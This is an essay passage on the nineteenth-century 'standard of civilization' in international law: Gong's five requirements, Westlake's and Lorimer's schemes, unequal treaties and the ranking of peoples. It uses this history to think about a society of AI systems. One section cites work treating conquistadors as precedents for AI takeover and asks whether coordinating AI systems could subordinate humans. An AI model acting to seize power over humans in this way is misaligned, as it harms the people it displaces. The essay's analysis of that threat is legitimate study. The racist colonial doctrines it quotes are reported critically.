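# The nineteenth-century "standard of civilization" and what it suggests about a society of AI systems

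## What was the "standard of civilization"?

The "standard of civilization" was the set of legal, administrative and diplomatic tests that a country outside Europe had to pass in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries before European governments and the United States would treat it as a full member of international society, equal to them in law. A country that failed might keep its ruler and formal independence but lose control of its courts and customs duties, and many lost their independence entirely. Buzan (2014), in *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, says the tests were used both to control membership and to justify colonialism.

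### What a full member had

A state is sovereign when it holds the highest authority over its own territory and answers to no outside power. International society is the group of states that accept common rules and treat one another as legal equals; nineteenth-century writers usually called it the "family of nations". A community joined through recognition, the act by which existing states accept it as a state with rights in international law. Many lawyers of the period held that a community had no legal standing until it was recognized (the constitutive theory of recognition), so a government could tax, legislate and field armies for centuries and still be considered an outsider.

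In 1860, an English court would have tried a French merchant accused of fraud in London under English law. Britain had just lowered its duties on French wine by treaty, but France had lowered duties on British goods in return, and either government could have refused the deal. A British merchant accused of the same fraud in Shanghai would have been tried by a British consul. China could not raise the duty on his cloth without foreign consent, and it had accepted these arrangements after losing a war. Prott (1987), in a review of Gerrit Gong's *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society*, cites the Treaty of Nanking of 1842 as an example of such "unequal treaties". Britain obtained it by threatening to bombard the city, and the settlement fixed China's tariffs at a low level and exempted foreigners from its courts.

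Lawyers call that exemption from local courts extraterritoriality, and they call the arrangements that granted it capitulations. According to Fidler's *The Return of the Standard of Civilization* (2001), Western governments used capitulations because they would not leave their nationals subject to the laws of a country they did not consider civilized.

States recognized as civilized were equal in law but not in influence. Perry Anderson (2023) recounts in *The Standard of Civilization* that the Congress of Vienna, which redrew the map of Europe in 1815, gave five Great Powers a formal rank above everyone else. Eight years earlier, Britain had bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark. But Danish courts went on trying foreigners in Denmark, a power that states not recognized as civilized lacked.

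### From treaties with Asian rulers to the United Nations

Before 1800, European crowns and trading companies signed treaties with rulers across Asia, from the Ottoman sultans to the princes of the Indian coast, usually without asking whether their institutions resembled Europe's. In China, early European visitors had little choice but to accept the Chinese way of conducting foreign relations, as Linklater (2016) points out in *The 'Standard of Civilisation' in World Politics*. The court expected envoys to kowtow, a prostration that acknowledged the emperor's superiority. Lord Macartney, whom George III sent in 1793, went down on one knee instead. Linklater treats this gesture as the symbol of a fundamental shift in power. That may put the shift too early, because Macartney went home without the trade concessions he had come for, and Britain could not dictate terms until it had fought a war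 with China half a century later.

The older law also justified conquest. It rested on natural law, meaning law that binds all peoples because reason or human nature shows it, and so it could justify punishing any of them. In the 1530s the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that American peoples who obstructed Spanish travel, trade and preaching had violated a universal right, so Spain could lawfully make war on them. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in 1625 that kings could punish grave violations of natural law even when they had not been injured themselves. On Anderson's account, Europeans had a full set of legal grounds for expansion by the end of the seventeenth century, decades before the first known use of the noun "civilization" in 1757. The nineteenth century replaced a law that supposedly covered all of humanity with one that belonged to a limited membership.

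Fidler, following the legal historian Wilhelm Grewe, finds that talk of "civilized nations" began to affect legal thinking only in the nineteenth century, as the European powers (Britain especially) spread their influence around the globe. In *Elements of International Law* (1836), which became the benchmark textbook, the American diplomat Henry Wheaton wrote that the public law of nations was, with few exceptions, "limited to the civilized and Christian people of Europe" and their descendants overseas. According to Anderson, the religious requirement then disappeared, and by 1873, when European jurists founded the Institut de Droit International, civilization alone sufficed. Gozzi (2007), in *History of International Law and Western Civilization*, instead describes the century's international law as that of a community that was "civilized" because it was Christian. The difference matters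 a good deal to a Muslim or Buddhist government, which could reform its courts but would not become Christian by doing so.

The circle of "civilized" states widened towards the end of the century, although it is hard to say exactly when any state joined it. China, Japan, Persia, Siam and Turkey all attended the first Hague Peace Conference in 1899. Anderson counts this as their graduation from "semi-barbarous" status, while Linklater places the entry of China and Turkey in the first part of the twentieth century. Foreign consuls still ran their own courts in Shanghai and Constantinople in 1899, so attending the conference cannot have given China and Turkey everything that membership gave Denmark. Most African rulers were never assessed against the standard. At the Berlin conference that opened in 1884, the powers settled the division of the continent among themselves.

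After the First World War, the League of Nations built the idea into its mandate system. The victors governed former German and Ottoman territories on the League's behalf until the League judged the inhabitants able to govern themselves. Article 22 of the League's Covenant called this a "sacred trust of civilization".

The formal idea collapsed after 1945. Buzan attributes the collapse to the right of self-determination, which opened membership to nearly all peoples. Linklater adds that a shift in power lay behind that right. The United States and the Soviet Union both professed to oppose colonialism, nationalist movements in the colonies had grown stronger, and much of the public in the imperial countries now accepted the case for independence. In Resolution 1514 of December 1960, the United Nations General Assembly rejected the argument that colonies should wait for self-government until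 Western governments thought them ready. The old vocabulary survives in the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which still lists "general principles of law recognized by civilized nations" among the rules the judges may apply. Prott traces this wording to the court's predecessor in 1920.

### A later name for an unwritten practice

No state or congress ever codified the standard. According to Buzan, the general practice was to measure other countries against whatever forms of government prevailed in Europe at the time. The standard therefore changed as Europe's own governments did. A government in Bangkok or Tokyo that wanted to qualify could copy European legal codes and ministries, but it had no official list of requirements and no tribunal to apply to.

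Fidler nevertheless describes the standard as a working principle of international law, and reports that the Western powers regarded it as customary law, which arises from what states regularly do in the belief that the law requires it. Customary law doesn't have to be written down. But when nobody has to spell out what a rule requires, whoever applies it has a lot of discretion, and the countries that applied this standard gained when they judged that another country had failed to meet it.

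Nineteenth-century lawyers wrote constantly about "civilized nations", but the use of "the standard of civilization" as the name for the whole practice owes much to two later scholars, Georg Schwarzenberger and Gerrit Gong. Schwarzenberger was a German Jewish émigré who taught law at University College London. In 1955, ten years after the practice had lost its official footing, he published an article called "The Standard of Civilisation in International Law". Its first page declared the link between civilization and international law "a basic question of International Law". He noted that his colleagues tended to leave the word "civilized" in the court's statute unexplained, and he called it "this embarrassing adjective". In a later book he reduced the test of a civilized state to whether it could and would protect the life, liberty and property of foreigners.

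Schwarzenberger also used the phrase in his writing on the laws of war. Chas (2025), in *Schwarzenberger, Ukraine, and the Standard of Civilisation*, reconstructs this use, in which the standard of civilization is the humane restraint that competes with military necessity. A rule against poisoned weapons, for instance, puts civilization ahead of a possible tactical advantage. In this sense, the standard limits how every belligerent may fight, including Britain and France, rather than determining which states are admitted.

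Gong's 1984 book focused on admission. He defined a standard of civilization as an expression of the assumptions a society uses to distinguish its members from outsiders. Fidler credits him with explaining the nineteenth-century standard as a response to a practical problem, how to protect Westerners and their property abroad, and a philosophical one, which countries deserved recognition and legal personality (the capacity to hold rights in international law). Gong also distilled five requirements from the scattered practice, and later writers have tended to work from his list. The book became a reference point for the English school, a group of international relations scholars who study states as members of a society with shared rules and institutions.

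Gong compared the standard to the rules that decide who is invited to join a club, in a passage that E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies* quotes. The comparison understates the coercion involved. A club leaves alone the people it turns down, and China had not asked to join. The English lawyer John Westlake, whom Linklater quotes, acknowledged that European states had needed to impose permanent diplomatic relations on the "Eastern empires". A country that then fell short of the standard had to accept foreign courts on its own soil.

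### Civilization as a condition and as a process

The standard was vague partly because "civilization" has two meanings. It can mean a condition that a society either has or has not reached, or the gradual process by which a society becomes more orderly, restrained or refined. A consul deciding whether a Siamese judge could try an Englishman needed the first meaning, because he had to answer yes or no. The second was more useful to an official explaining why his government should rule a colony for another fifty years, since it implied that the inhabitants could advance but had not yet done so.

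Europeans tended to apply the first meaning to themselves and the second to other people. The sociologist Norbert Elias, whose study of the "civilizing process" appeared in 1939, traced European manners and self-control to centuries of slow change, much of it in royal courts. In Linklater's summary, Elias held that by the nineteenth century Europeans had largely forgotten this history and believed that they were civilized by nature and that their civilization could not be reversed. Linklater objects that Elias said little about the empires, although Europeans formed their idea of themselves as civilized partly by comparing themselves with the peoples they were conquering.

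Reformers in Asia had good reason to take up the process meaning, because it allowed countries not yet considered civilized to become so. New words for civilization entered several languages in the late nineteenth century: *siwilai* in Siam, *bunmei* in Japan, and *wen-ming* in China. *Outline of a Theory of Civilization* (1875), by the Japanese reformer Fukuzawa Yukichi, argued that Japan had to reproduce the main features of Western political development to stay independent. His reasoning was strategic, and he did not admire everything he recommended. The treatment of China showed what might happen to a country that reformed too slowly.

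But if civilization was a process, somebody had to decide when it was complete, and Europeans reserved that decision for themselves. According to Linklater, few of them expected more than a handful of non-European societies to complete it within the coming decades, so a country could remain classed as not yet civilized for a very long time. The idea that advanced societies must help others advance outlived the standard. Buzan links the colonial duty to raise "less advanced" peoples with the post-1945 duty to give aid to the "less developed".

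### Why writers on AI turn to this history

European expansion interests some writers on artificial intelligence because the Europeans often fought one another and came out ahead anyway. The governments that met at Berlin in 1884 were rivals, and thirty years later most of them were at war. They still agreed on rules for sharing out Africa, and those rules gave the people who lived there little protection. Daniel Kokotajlo, in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), finds the same pattern in conquests three centuries older. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against fellow conquistadors while conquering Peru. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be "pretty good at coordinating too", even while they compete fiercely, though he offers the cases as suggestive and not as proof. *Artificial Persons* (2026)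 considers a more peaceful version of the problem, in which humans and artificial persons might share one constitutional order or deal with each other as two separate peoples. If AI systems formed something like an international society, with rules that kept order among its members, would those rules also protect humans, or would humans be in the position that China and Siam once were?

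## What did a country have to show to count as civilized?

Prott's review of *The Standard of 'Civilization'* lists the five requirements that Gong distilled. They describe the standard in its most developed form, so a government in the 1850s may not have faced all of them.

### Gong's five requirements

A civilized state guaranteed basic rights to life, dignity and property, and freedom of travel, commerce and religion. The rights of foreigners counted most. A consul would ask whether a merchant from his country could own a warehouse, travel inland and attend a church service without trouble from officials. Japan fell short on religious freedom. In the late 1860s its government exiled some 3,000 Japanese Christians from a village near Nagasaki, and Western diplomats protested. The Iwakura mission, a party of senior officials who left Japan in December 1871 to ask the United States and Europe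 for better treaties, heard the same complaint abroad. In 1873 the government took down the public notices that banned Christianity. The victims were Japanese subjects, so Western governments did sometimes look beyond their own nationals, although it surely helped that the victims were fellow Christians.

The state also needed a bureaucracy that could run its affairs fairly efficiently and organize its defence. An observer would look for ministries whose orders took effect in the provinces, regular taxes, and an army that obeyed the government. The United States applied such a test to Cuba, which its troops had taken from Spain in 1898. A treaty of 1903 let the United States intervene to maintain "a government adequate for the protection of life, property and individual liberty". When a revolt broke out in 1906 and the Cuban president resigned, the United States appointed its own governor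 and kept troops on the island until 1909. Cuba was a Christian country with a Spanish legal tradition, and other states already recognized it as independent, but its government still had to show that it could keep order.

Under Gong's next requirement, a civilized state followed international law, including the laws of war, and maintained courts, codes and published laws that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike. Lawyers often judged these international and domestic requirements separately. Japan worked on the domestic requirements in the 1880s and 1890s, drafting criminal, civil and procedural codes with the help of foreign experts. In July 1894, Britain signed a treaty agreeing to give up its consular courts in Japan in five years' time (Lai 2014, *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*).

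About two weeks later Japan declared war on China, and European lawyers judged both countries on how they fought. In an 1895 lecture, the Oxford professor Thomas Holland praised Japan for treating wounded Chinese prisoners and for not employing privateers (private ships licensed to seize enemy vessels). He faulted China for staying out of the Geneva Convention on the care of the wounded, and he thought its courts and legal codes gave Western governments no reason to surrender their privileges. Holland also said that Japanese troops at Port Arthur had gone on killing civilians, including women and children, for four days "in cold blood". Apart from this "lamentable outburst of savagery", he concluded, Japan had behaved in a manner "worthy of the most civilized nations of Western Europe". Holland cannot have been applying the laws of war very strictly if he reached that verdict despite a four-day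 massacre. The Japanese government was delighted with the lecture and distributed a translation to its officers.

Permanent channels for diplomacy were easier to observe. A civilized state let foreign ministers live in its capital and posted its own ministers abroad. Holland thought China met this requirement and called the Chinese "well versed in the ceremonial of embassy and the conduct of diplomacy". Five years later, Chinese forces besieged the foreign legations in Beijing, and Chinese soldiers killed the German minister. The English textbook writer T. J. Lawrence, who had been hopeful about China's prospects in 1895, reacted by excluding it from the community of international law in 1901 and listing only Turkey and Japan as qualified. The reviser of the 1904 edition of Wheaton's textbook thought the attack had gone far towards depriving China of whatever standing it had acquired.

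Finally, a state had to conform broadly to the accepted customs of international society. Gong's examples of unacceptable customs are slavery, polygamy and suttee, the burning of a Hindu widow on her husband's funeral pyre. Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, was Christian and had defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, but slavery was still widespread there when it applied to join the League of Nations in 1923. The League admitted it only after it had promised to act against slavery and the slave trade. Italy used the survival of slavery to help justify invading the country in 1935.

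### Westlake's test of government

Ninety years before Gong's book, the Cambridge professor John Westlake proposed a single test, based on government, in place of a list. In *The Collected Papers of John Westlake on Public International Law* (1914), a posthumous volume that reprints his 1894 text, Westlake argued that Europeans arriving among American or African peoples needed a government under which they could carry on "the complex life to which they have been accustomed in their homes". That government also had to prevent European powers from fighting over the same ground and leave the natives at least as secure and well off as before. International law would treat the natives as civilized if they could supply such a government, and as uncivilized if only Europeans could. Westlake's test excluded the mind and morals of individuals and the domestic habits a traveller might notice.

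The "Asiatic empires" passed this test. Their family relations and criminal law differed so much from Europe's that Westlake thought Europeans living there needed a separate legal system under their own consuls, but the empires ordinarily kept order with their own forces. European states made treaties with them on customs duties and postal services, and observed the laws of war when fighting them. They could acquire the empires' territory by conquest or cession, but not by claiming to have discovered it or by occupying it as though it had no sovereign. Most of the peoples whom Europeans had met in Africa and America failed the test, though Westlake considered Mexico and Peru before the Spanish conquest closer to states.

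A country could therefore pass Westlake's test and fall well short of Gong's five requirements, as China did in 1894. Westlake wanted to know whose land Europeans could simply occupy. Gong's list describes what a government needed before it could claim full equality and an end to the consuls' courts.

Westlake's test was mostly about serving foreigners, since two of the three tasks he gave a government were for the Europeans' benefit. The third protected the natives, but he measured it against their life before the Europeans came, and a self-governing people would already meet that standard. An African kingdom that had kept the peace among its own subjects for centuries could still fail because it had never needed to enforce mining leases and could not provide courts, police and land titles for newcomers.

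He also assumed that the "inflow of the white race" could not be stopped where there was land to cultivate, ore to mine, sport to enjoy or curiosity to satisfy. He imagined an opponent who wanted to keep whites out, and answered that this too would require a government on the spot. His answer shows that the test considered a government's strength as well as what it did for Europeans. He described the regions that failed as having no native government "capable of controlling white men", so a ruler with enough soldiers to police European traders had a good chance of passing, even if the ruler did little to make them comfortable.

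### Was the standard circular?

Gong himself pointed out that the standard reflected the norms of liberal European civilization, and that countries that did not follow those norms were "by circular logic" not civilized. To learn what civilized states do, one must already know which states are civilized, and nineteenth-century lawyers assumed that the European ones were.

When Japanese troops first entered Port Arthur, they killed men out of uniform they found carrying rifles. In his lecture, Holland excused this because it had "the sanction of recent European precedent", without asking whether that precedent was civilized.

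A state can still pass a circular test like this one. If "civilized" means "does as Europeans do", its government can find out what Europeans do and copy it. HKW's *Das Mass der Zivilisation* describes how Europeans told other states that they could win sovereignty by meeting the standard, and how Japan made significant changes to its society and government as a result. But the circularity undermines the claim that the standard measured civilization in general. Supporting that claim would take a standard that France or Britain might fail.

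The charge also needs qualifying, because the powers sometimes wanted more from other countries than they had at home. In 1894 England had no civil code and no criminal code, yet Englishmen expected Japan to have both before they would trust its courts.

### Could a government know that it had passed?

International lawyers admitted in their textbooks that they could not say how much civilization was enough. Lawrence wrote in 1895 that "it is difficult to define the exact amount", and he left each case to the powers that had to deal with it. Thomas Walker, writing in the same year, called the term "purely relative". Lassa Oppenheim, whose textbook appeared in 1905, tried to be more definite, writing that a state seeking admission had to be civilized and had to have "constant intercourse" with the existing members. Intercourse can be checked, but requiring a state to be civilized only repeats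 the word that needed explaining. He considered the status of Persia, Siam, China, Korea and Abyssinia doubtful, writing that their governments and peoples could not yet understand and carry out the rules of international law "in every respect". Presumably no country could do so in every respect, and Oppenheim did not say how close a country had to come.

These writers also disagreed about how a country was admitted. Lawrence thought it needed the acceptance of all existing members, or at least of "the most important of them". Walker required "regular recognition" but did not define it. William Hall thought a country hardly needed any express act of accession. So a government could have trouble finding out whether it had already been admitted.

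Lai concludes that there was never a standard, only a way of talking, and objects that Gong's book makes admission look like an orderly procedure in which countries that qualified were let in. Drawing on the legal historian Martti Koskenniemi, Lai argues that diplomats settled each case separately, by bargaining and for reasons of state, while lawyers tried to find a rule in decisions that did not follow one. On this view, "civilization" became a respectable cover for power politics.

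The reception of the Iwakura mission supports Lai. Hamilton Fish, the American secretary of state, sympathized with the Japanese request for new treaties but did nothing substantial about it. The European governments pointed to the most-favoured-nation clauses in their existing treaties, which entitled each of them to any advantage Japan gave another country. They had a good commercial reason to refuse the request, whatever they thought of Japanese courts, because they intended to collect any new benefits Japan offered the Americans and keep all their old privileges.

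Two other scholars describe "civilization" as something other than a legal test. Tzouvala's *Capitalism As Civilisation* treats it as a pattern of legal argument that tied a community's rights in international law to the way it governed itself. Lawyers could use this pattern to argue for or against admission, which helps explain why Japanese jurists took it up so readily. Martina Zago's *Civilization as an Aesthetic Concept* (*Global Studies Quarterly*, 2025) argues that talk of civilization worked more as an elusive cultural marker than as a legal standard that a country could achieve. The Japanese jurist Senga Tsurutarō had noticed something similar at the time, that Europeans who spoke of civilized states were largely expressing their own subjective view of the world. If Zago is right, how a country looked to Europeans mattered in ways that Gong's list does not capture. Lai mentions that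 Western observers watched the war of 1894 from British warships, partly out of interest in seeing Asian soldiers in Western uniforms fight with Western rifles.

Because nobody could tell candidates what would suffice, they overprepared, trying to leave no grounds for criticism in any area. They rewrote their laws, signed conventions, attended conferences and tried to remake their national character. Lai compares these efforts to answer sheets handed in for an examination with no published questions.

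Westlake wanted claims to territory to rest on something easier to measure than civilizing influence. A Portuguese statesman had claimed African territory for his country partly on the ground that its trade was gradually civilizing the inhabitants. Westlake objected that rival powers would value such influence differently. He wrote that a title to territory should rest on facts to which one could apply a "yard measure", such as real occupation. The same objection applies to judgments about whether China or Siam was civilized. But Westlake was writing about disputes between European states, which might go to war over an unclear rule, while China and Siam could not insist on a clearer one.

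### Tests that moved

An unwritten standard is also easy to change. The Geneva Convention that Holland blamed China for ignoring dated only from 1864, so no country could have failed that test a generation earlier. Slavery is a more serious example. British colonists legally owned slaves until the 1830s, and the United States had nearly four million enslaved people in 1860, but no European power set up consular courts in the United States because of slavery. By the end of the century, Europeans counted slavery among the marks of an uncivilized country.

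In the Treaty of Paris of 1856, the European powers declared the Ottoman Empire admitted to the advantages of European public law. Half a century later, their consuls were still trying foreigners in Constantinople, so the empire lacked the main benefit of admission. Lawyers explained that Ottoman civilization had not yet reached the Western level, though it had apparently been high enough for admission in 1856.

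Some of these changes to the standard are easy to defend. A rule against slavery is better than no rule, even if it was adopted late. Lawyers thought less of China after 1900, but this does not show that the test had changed, since governments had long objected to attacks on ambassadors. The changes were unfair because candidates had to meet each new requirement to be admitted, while existing members could take as long as they liked to meet it and kept full control of their courts in the meantime.

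### What a government could prove

Some items on Gong's list were still easy to check. Anyone could find out whether Japan had a criminal code, whether it had joined the Geneva Convention and whether it kept a legation in London. The order of events suggests that such things mattered. Japan drafted its codes, then Britain agreed to close its consular courts there, and other powers signed similar treaties within a year. The courts closed in 1899. Victory over China cannot have persuaded the British, who signed before Japan declared war. Lai answers that a defeat, or worse conduct by Japan's troops, could still have undone the agreement. Britain may also have had strategic reasons for wanting Japan's friendship. Reform may therefore not have been enough by itself, but neither point shows that Japan could have got the treaty without it.

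Other items were much harder to check. According to Prott, the minimum requirements that Gong discusses included the independence of judges from the executive. Foreign observers could not tell from a written code how a magistrate would treat a foreigner who sued the governor's cousin, and they might watch a court for years and still disagree about whether its judges were independent.

Conduct in war was even harder to verify, and much of the evidence came from the countries seeking recognition. Ariga Nagao, legal adviser to Japan's Second Army, published a treatise in French in 1896 to show Europeans that his country had obeyed the laws of war. He admitted seeing about two thousand bodies in Port Arthur but estimated that only about five hundred were noncombatants. Takahashi Sakue, the navy's adviser, followed with a book in English in 1899, for which Holland wrote the preface. China had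 no professional international lawyers to answer them. Holland knew about the killing at Port Arthur partly because European attachés and reporters had seen it, but on less notorious matters a reader in London had to rely mainly on the Japanese account.

Britain's 1902 commercial treaty with China combined the clear and unclear tests in one sentence. Britain would give up its extraterritorial rights "when she is satisfied" that the state of Chinese law, the arrangements for administering it "and other considerations" justified doing so. China could publish its laws and invite foreigners to inspect its courts, but it could not know what the other considerations were, and only Britain could say when it was satisfied. Britain gave up the rights in 1943, when the two countries were allies against Japan.

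## How were peoples ranked, and what did each rank entitle them to?

While Britain decided whether it was satisfied with Chinese courts, China was neither a full member of the family of nations nor wholly outside it. James Lorimer, who taught public law at Edinburgh and had helped found the Institut de Droit International, tried to fit positions like China's into a general scheme in *The Institutes of the Law of Nations* (1883). He divided humanity into three "concentric zones", civilised, barbarous and savage. He held that civilised peoples had a right to "plenary political recognition", barbarous peoples to "partial political recognition", and savage peoples to "natural or mere human recognition".

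### Three zones of humanity

Plenary recognition went to the existing states of Europe, to their colonies so far as people of European descent lived in them, and to the independent states of North and South America. These states let one another's courts try their citizens and usually accepted the judgments, though a German divorce, for instance, would not end a marriage contracted in France.

The most valuable right of recognised states was probably the right to be left alone. Lorimer held that a recognised state could govern itself badly without giving other states a reason to interfere, as long as it respected their rights. In 1882 the Russian government was failing to protect its Jewish subjects from persecution. Lorimer wrote that Britain could protest in a friendly way or withdraw its ambassador, but could not intervene for the victims while it still recognised Russia.

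Partial recognition covered the Ottoman Empire, Persia, the separate states of Central Asia, China, Siam and Japan. They could make treaties and exchange ambassadors, and their law applied to their own citizens within their borders. Foreigners had separate courts, which in many cases also heard disputes between a foreigner and a local. Lorimer placed these states midway between recognised and protected states, but said they kept moving towards protected status because their treatment of their own citizens so often called for interference "on grounds of humanity". Persecuting a minority could therefore bring intervention against the Ottoman Empire but only a diplomatic protest against Russia.

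He did not think the powers applied this rank consistently. Of the partially recognised states, only Turkey had sat in the councils of Europe, and he saw no just reason to keep the others out. China had a standing grievance against Britain over the opium trade but no congress where it could raise it, although every state in Europe received its ambassadors. He would have given China a seat, and a vote too if votes were proportional. But he complained that diplomats treated Ottoman ambassadors too well. The Treaty of Paris had put the British ambassador in Constantinople and the Ottoman ambassador in London on the same footing, and he found it hard to imagine a more "absurd or even ludicrous" result.

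Everyone else had only human recognition. In Lorimer's view they formed no states, so the law between states did not cover them, but natural law still did. A civilised nation that could do nothing to help such a people had to leave them alone, even if they enslaved and killed one another. If it could help, it had a duty to do so and a right to act as their guardian. The guardian could put their present wishes "wholly aside" and follow what they would supposedly want once civilised. The people could not rebut this, since any objection would only express the present wishes the guardian was free to ignore.

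Lorimer considered war to establish guardianship lawful, within limits. He condemned force beyond what guardianship required as subjugation or slavery, and he held that a people could lawfully resist as far as necessary to preserve its separate existence. Guardianship also had to be worth its cost. He thought the Zulu war of 1879 was not, because one month of it had cost at least £1.5 million, enough to bring Scotland's learned institutions up to the best continental level. He would have defended the British colony and left the Zulus alone for another generation. That would have spared many Zulu lives, but he reached this conclusion largely by comparing the war with other uses of British money.

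### What followed when each broke a treaty

Suppose Denmark, Siam and an African chief had each promised Britain to limit their customs duties, and each then charged a British trader double.

In Denmark, the trader would sue in a Danish court. Westlake held that a trader's government should normally accept the result unless the injustice was flagrant. The British government could also protest, propose arbitration or raise its own duties on Danish goods. Denmark could do the same if Britain broke the treaty. Britain might still get its way because it was stronger, but the two governments would argue under the same rules.

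In 1855 Siam promised to charge no more than three per cent on British imports. Its king could use diplomats to defend himself if Siam broke that promise, and to complain if Britain broke its word. Westlake thought the laws of war would still protect Siam if the quarrel led to war. But Britain would not let a Siamese judge decide a British trader's case, and Siam could not retaliate by putting Englishmen in Bangkok under its own courts. In the 1880s Siam also had no seat at a congress where it could put its case to the other powers.

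In a treaty of September 1889, the Makololo chiefs, in what is now Malawi, agreed to let British subjects enter their country, trade there and own property under local law. Any dispute over duties, including one between a British trader and a chief, went to a representative of the queen, whose decision would be "binding and final". In Westlake's account, the chiefs had no claim under international law if Britain broke the treaty, because he left the treatment of such peoples to the conscience of the state that ruled them.

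He nevertheless admired this treaty, because it dealt only with things the chiefs understood. He dismissed one that Umtasa, a chief in Manica, made a year later with a representative of the British South Africa Company. It gave the company the right to run banks, mint coins, build tramways and supply electric light. Westlake argued that a people could not give away what it did not understand, including sovereignty. His rule protected Umtasa from an absurd bargain, but it also let a European state acquire sovereignty over Umtasa's country without the chief's consent.

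A chief's grant of land could have legal force, but the law protected the buyer. If a Makololo chief sold a plot to a German and Britain later took over the country, international law entitled Germany to insist that Britain respect the sale. If the buyer was British, Britain had only a moral duty to respect it.

In January 1885 John Kasson, the American delegate at the Berlin conference, proposed that the powers should aim to obtain the voluntary consent of African inhabitants before taking their country, unless the inhabitants had provoked the attack. The German official in the chair replied that the conference hesitated to express an opinion. Westlake defended the refusal, arguing that if titles depended on consent, rival powers could always find fault with one another's treaties by asking which chief had the authority to sign or whether he had followed the proper forms. That was a real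 danger, but the powers avoided it by giving African signatures very little weight.

### Partial members and Indian princes

Oppenheim's textbook instead described a single circle of members. States he considered doubtful, such as China and Abyssinia, had treaties and full diplomatic relations with the members, and were inside the circle for some purposes and outside it for others. Where a state remained outside, the members could treat it at their discretion, and Oppenheim admitted that they often acted arbitrarily and barbarously. Westlake had already written that outside states could enter parts of international law without entering all of it, as China and Japan had done.

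Under this approach, a reforming government could try to enter the circle one subject at a time. Lorimer's ranks had wider effects, since he thought that if he distrusted a country's courts, its ambassadors should also have fewer rights. His ranking also placed some countries oddly. He listed only Turkey and Asian states as partially recognised, so Christian Abyssinia fell by default into his "savage" category, as did Morocco, which had been making treaties with European governments for centuries.

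India's princes had less standing than any of these countries. About six hundred princes had courts and titles, and the ruler of Hyderabad had more subjects than the king of Siam. Those subjects did not count as British subjects in British India, where a man from Hyderabad had to naturalise as a Frenchman did. Yet Westlake concluded that the princes had "no international existence". They could not deal officially with foreign states or with one another. If two princes wanted to hand over each other's criminals, each had to arrange this with the British government. A prince needed British consent to employ a European, and could accept a foreign medal or academic honour only through the British.

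Many princes had treaties, some dating from when the East India Company dealt with their ancestors as foreign powers. According to Westlake, the British interpreted every prince's position by the principles they had most recently applied to any of them. In 1875 they tried the Gaekwar, the ruler of Baroda, for attempting to poison the British representative at his court. They called this a breach of his loyalty to the crown, although no treaty with Baroda required loyalty. In 1891, after British officials were killed in Manipur, they tried several Manipuris for rebellion, including the man who had taken the throne. That August the government of India published a notification that the principles of international law "have no bearing upon" its relations with the native states.

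Hyderabad ranked below Siam because Britain had absorbed it, regardless of what anyone thought of its courts and ministries. Lorimer had allowed for this by limiting partial recognition to old Asian states that had "not become European dependencies". A people's rank therefore depended both on what Europeans thought of its institutions and on whether they had conquered it.

### How typical was the scheme?

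Much of what Lorimer described was already ordinary practice. Parliament had passed a statute on British courts abroad in 1843, forty years before his book. The idea of guardianship was older, and in an 1831 case that Westlake cites, Chief Justice John Marshall compared the relation between Native Americans and the United States to that of "a ward to his guardian". A House of Commons committee reported in 1837 that contact with Europeans had on the whole been a calamity for "savage nations", and it wanted the executive government to take charge of protecting them. Snow (1919), in *The Question of Aborigines in the Law and Practice of Nations*, prepared for the American State Department, still assumed that a colonising state would put native peoples under a special regime to fit them for civilisation.

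British legal writing in general was moving in the same direction. *A conceptual history of recognition in British international legal thought* describes how British writers turned to Christianity, civilisation and progress as tests that barred non-European communities. According to *James Lorimer and the character of sovereigns*, lawyers in the late nineteenth century were preoccupied with the state that was not quite fully sovereign.

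The philosophy behind the scheme was more unusual. Fitzmaurice, in *James Lorimer*, calls Lorimer a natural lawyer among the positivists, who based international law on what states had agreed to. Lorimer had attended chemistry lectures as a student in Berlin, and later said he had learnt more law from the chemists than from the jurists. He believed unequal power was a natural fact and that unequal rights should follow from it. He wanted this even in Europe, with small states ranked legally below great ones, though he feared that ranking them was practically impossible. Fitzmaurice finds this idea of partial or relative recognition "alien to modern ideas". Diplomats of the time did not fully accept it either, since they had given Ottoman ambassadors equal footing, which greatly annoyed Lorimer.

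### Could a people move up?

In defining the zones, Lorimer wrote that they might arise from "peculiarities of race" or from "various stages of development in the same race", and he went on to argue for both explanations.

Sometimes he described a people's rank as something that could change. He wrote that if Japan kept up its progress for another twenty years, the question of its plenary recognition might have to be settled. Britain closed its consular courts there sixteen years later. He compared "barbarians" of capable races to children, who lack legal rights only until they grow up. He defended the French conquest of Algeria by saying that the Barbary States of North Africa had been little better than bands of robbers, but added that Algeria could still have earned recognition by coming to respect life and property. States could also lose recognition, and he hoped that this threat would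 warn a declining state of its coming "international extinction".

Elsewhere he treated the ranks as fixed. He borrowed the category of "congenital imbecility" from domestic law and held that a race in this condition would always need guardians. He said that whether any such race existed was a question for physiologists, yet he ranked particular peoples himself. He wrote that in the United States the law had "outrun fact" by recognising black people as the equals of whites, and that the Turks were sinking into the position "for which nature has designed them". He also doubted that Muslim states would return the recognition they asked for.

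Lorimer also raised the possibility that some peoples had political ideals that would always differ from Europe's and were just as valuable. In that case, Europeans should judge each of these peoples by its progress towards its own ideals. Fitzmaurice quotes this passage for its resemblance to later thinking. If Lorimer had accepted the idea, he would have had to stop ranking all peoples on a single ladder, or at least stop assuming that Europe stood at the top. He left the question to future students of ethnology and kept his ranking in the meantime.

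Whether guardianship was temporary or permanent mattered a great deal to the people under it, but the two looked the same from day to day, since in both cases foreigners governed them and could overrule their wishes. Lorimer offered no test for telling a people that was learning slowly from one that would always need a guardian. He also warned guardians not to give up their role in the mere hope that doing so would produce the missing capacity, so a people could not prove itself by governing itself. The guardian would judge when the ward was ready, and stood to lose a territory by saying yes. Lorimer gave a rough date for Japan, which no foreign power governed, but none for the peoples who had guardians.

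## Why did existing members get to decide who belonged?

The governments that decided whether China or Siam belonged to the family of nations had as much at stake as Lorimer's guardians, because a new full member could ask to regain control of its courts and customs duties. Leading European writers on the law of nations in the eighteenth century had not thought this was a decision for any government to make.

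### From a law for every people to a law for members

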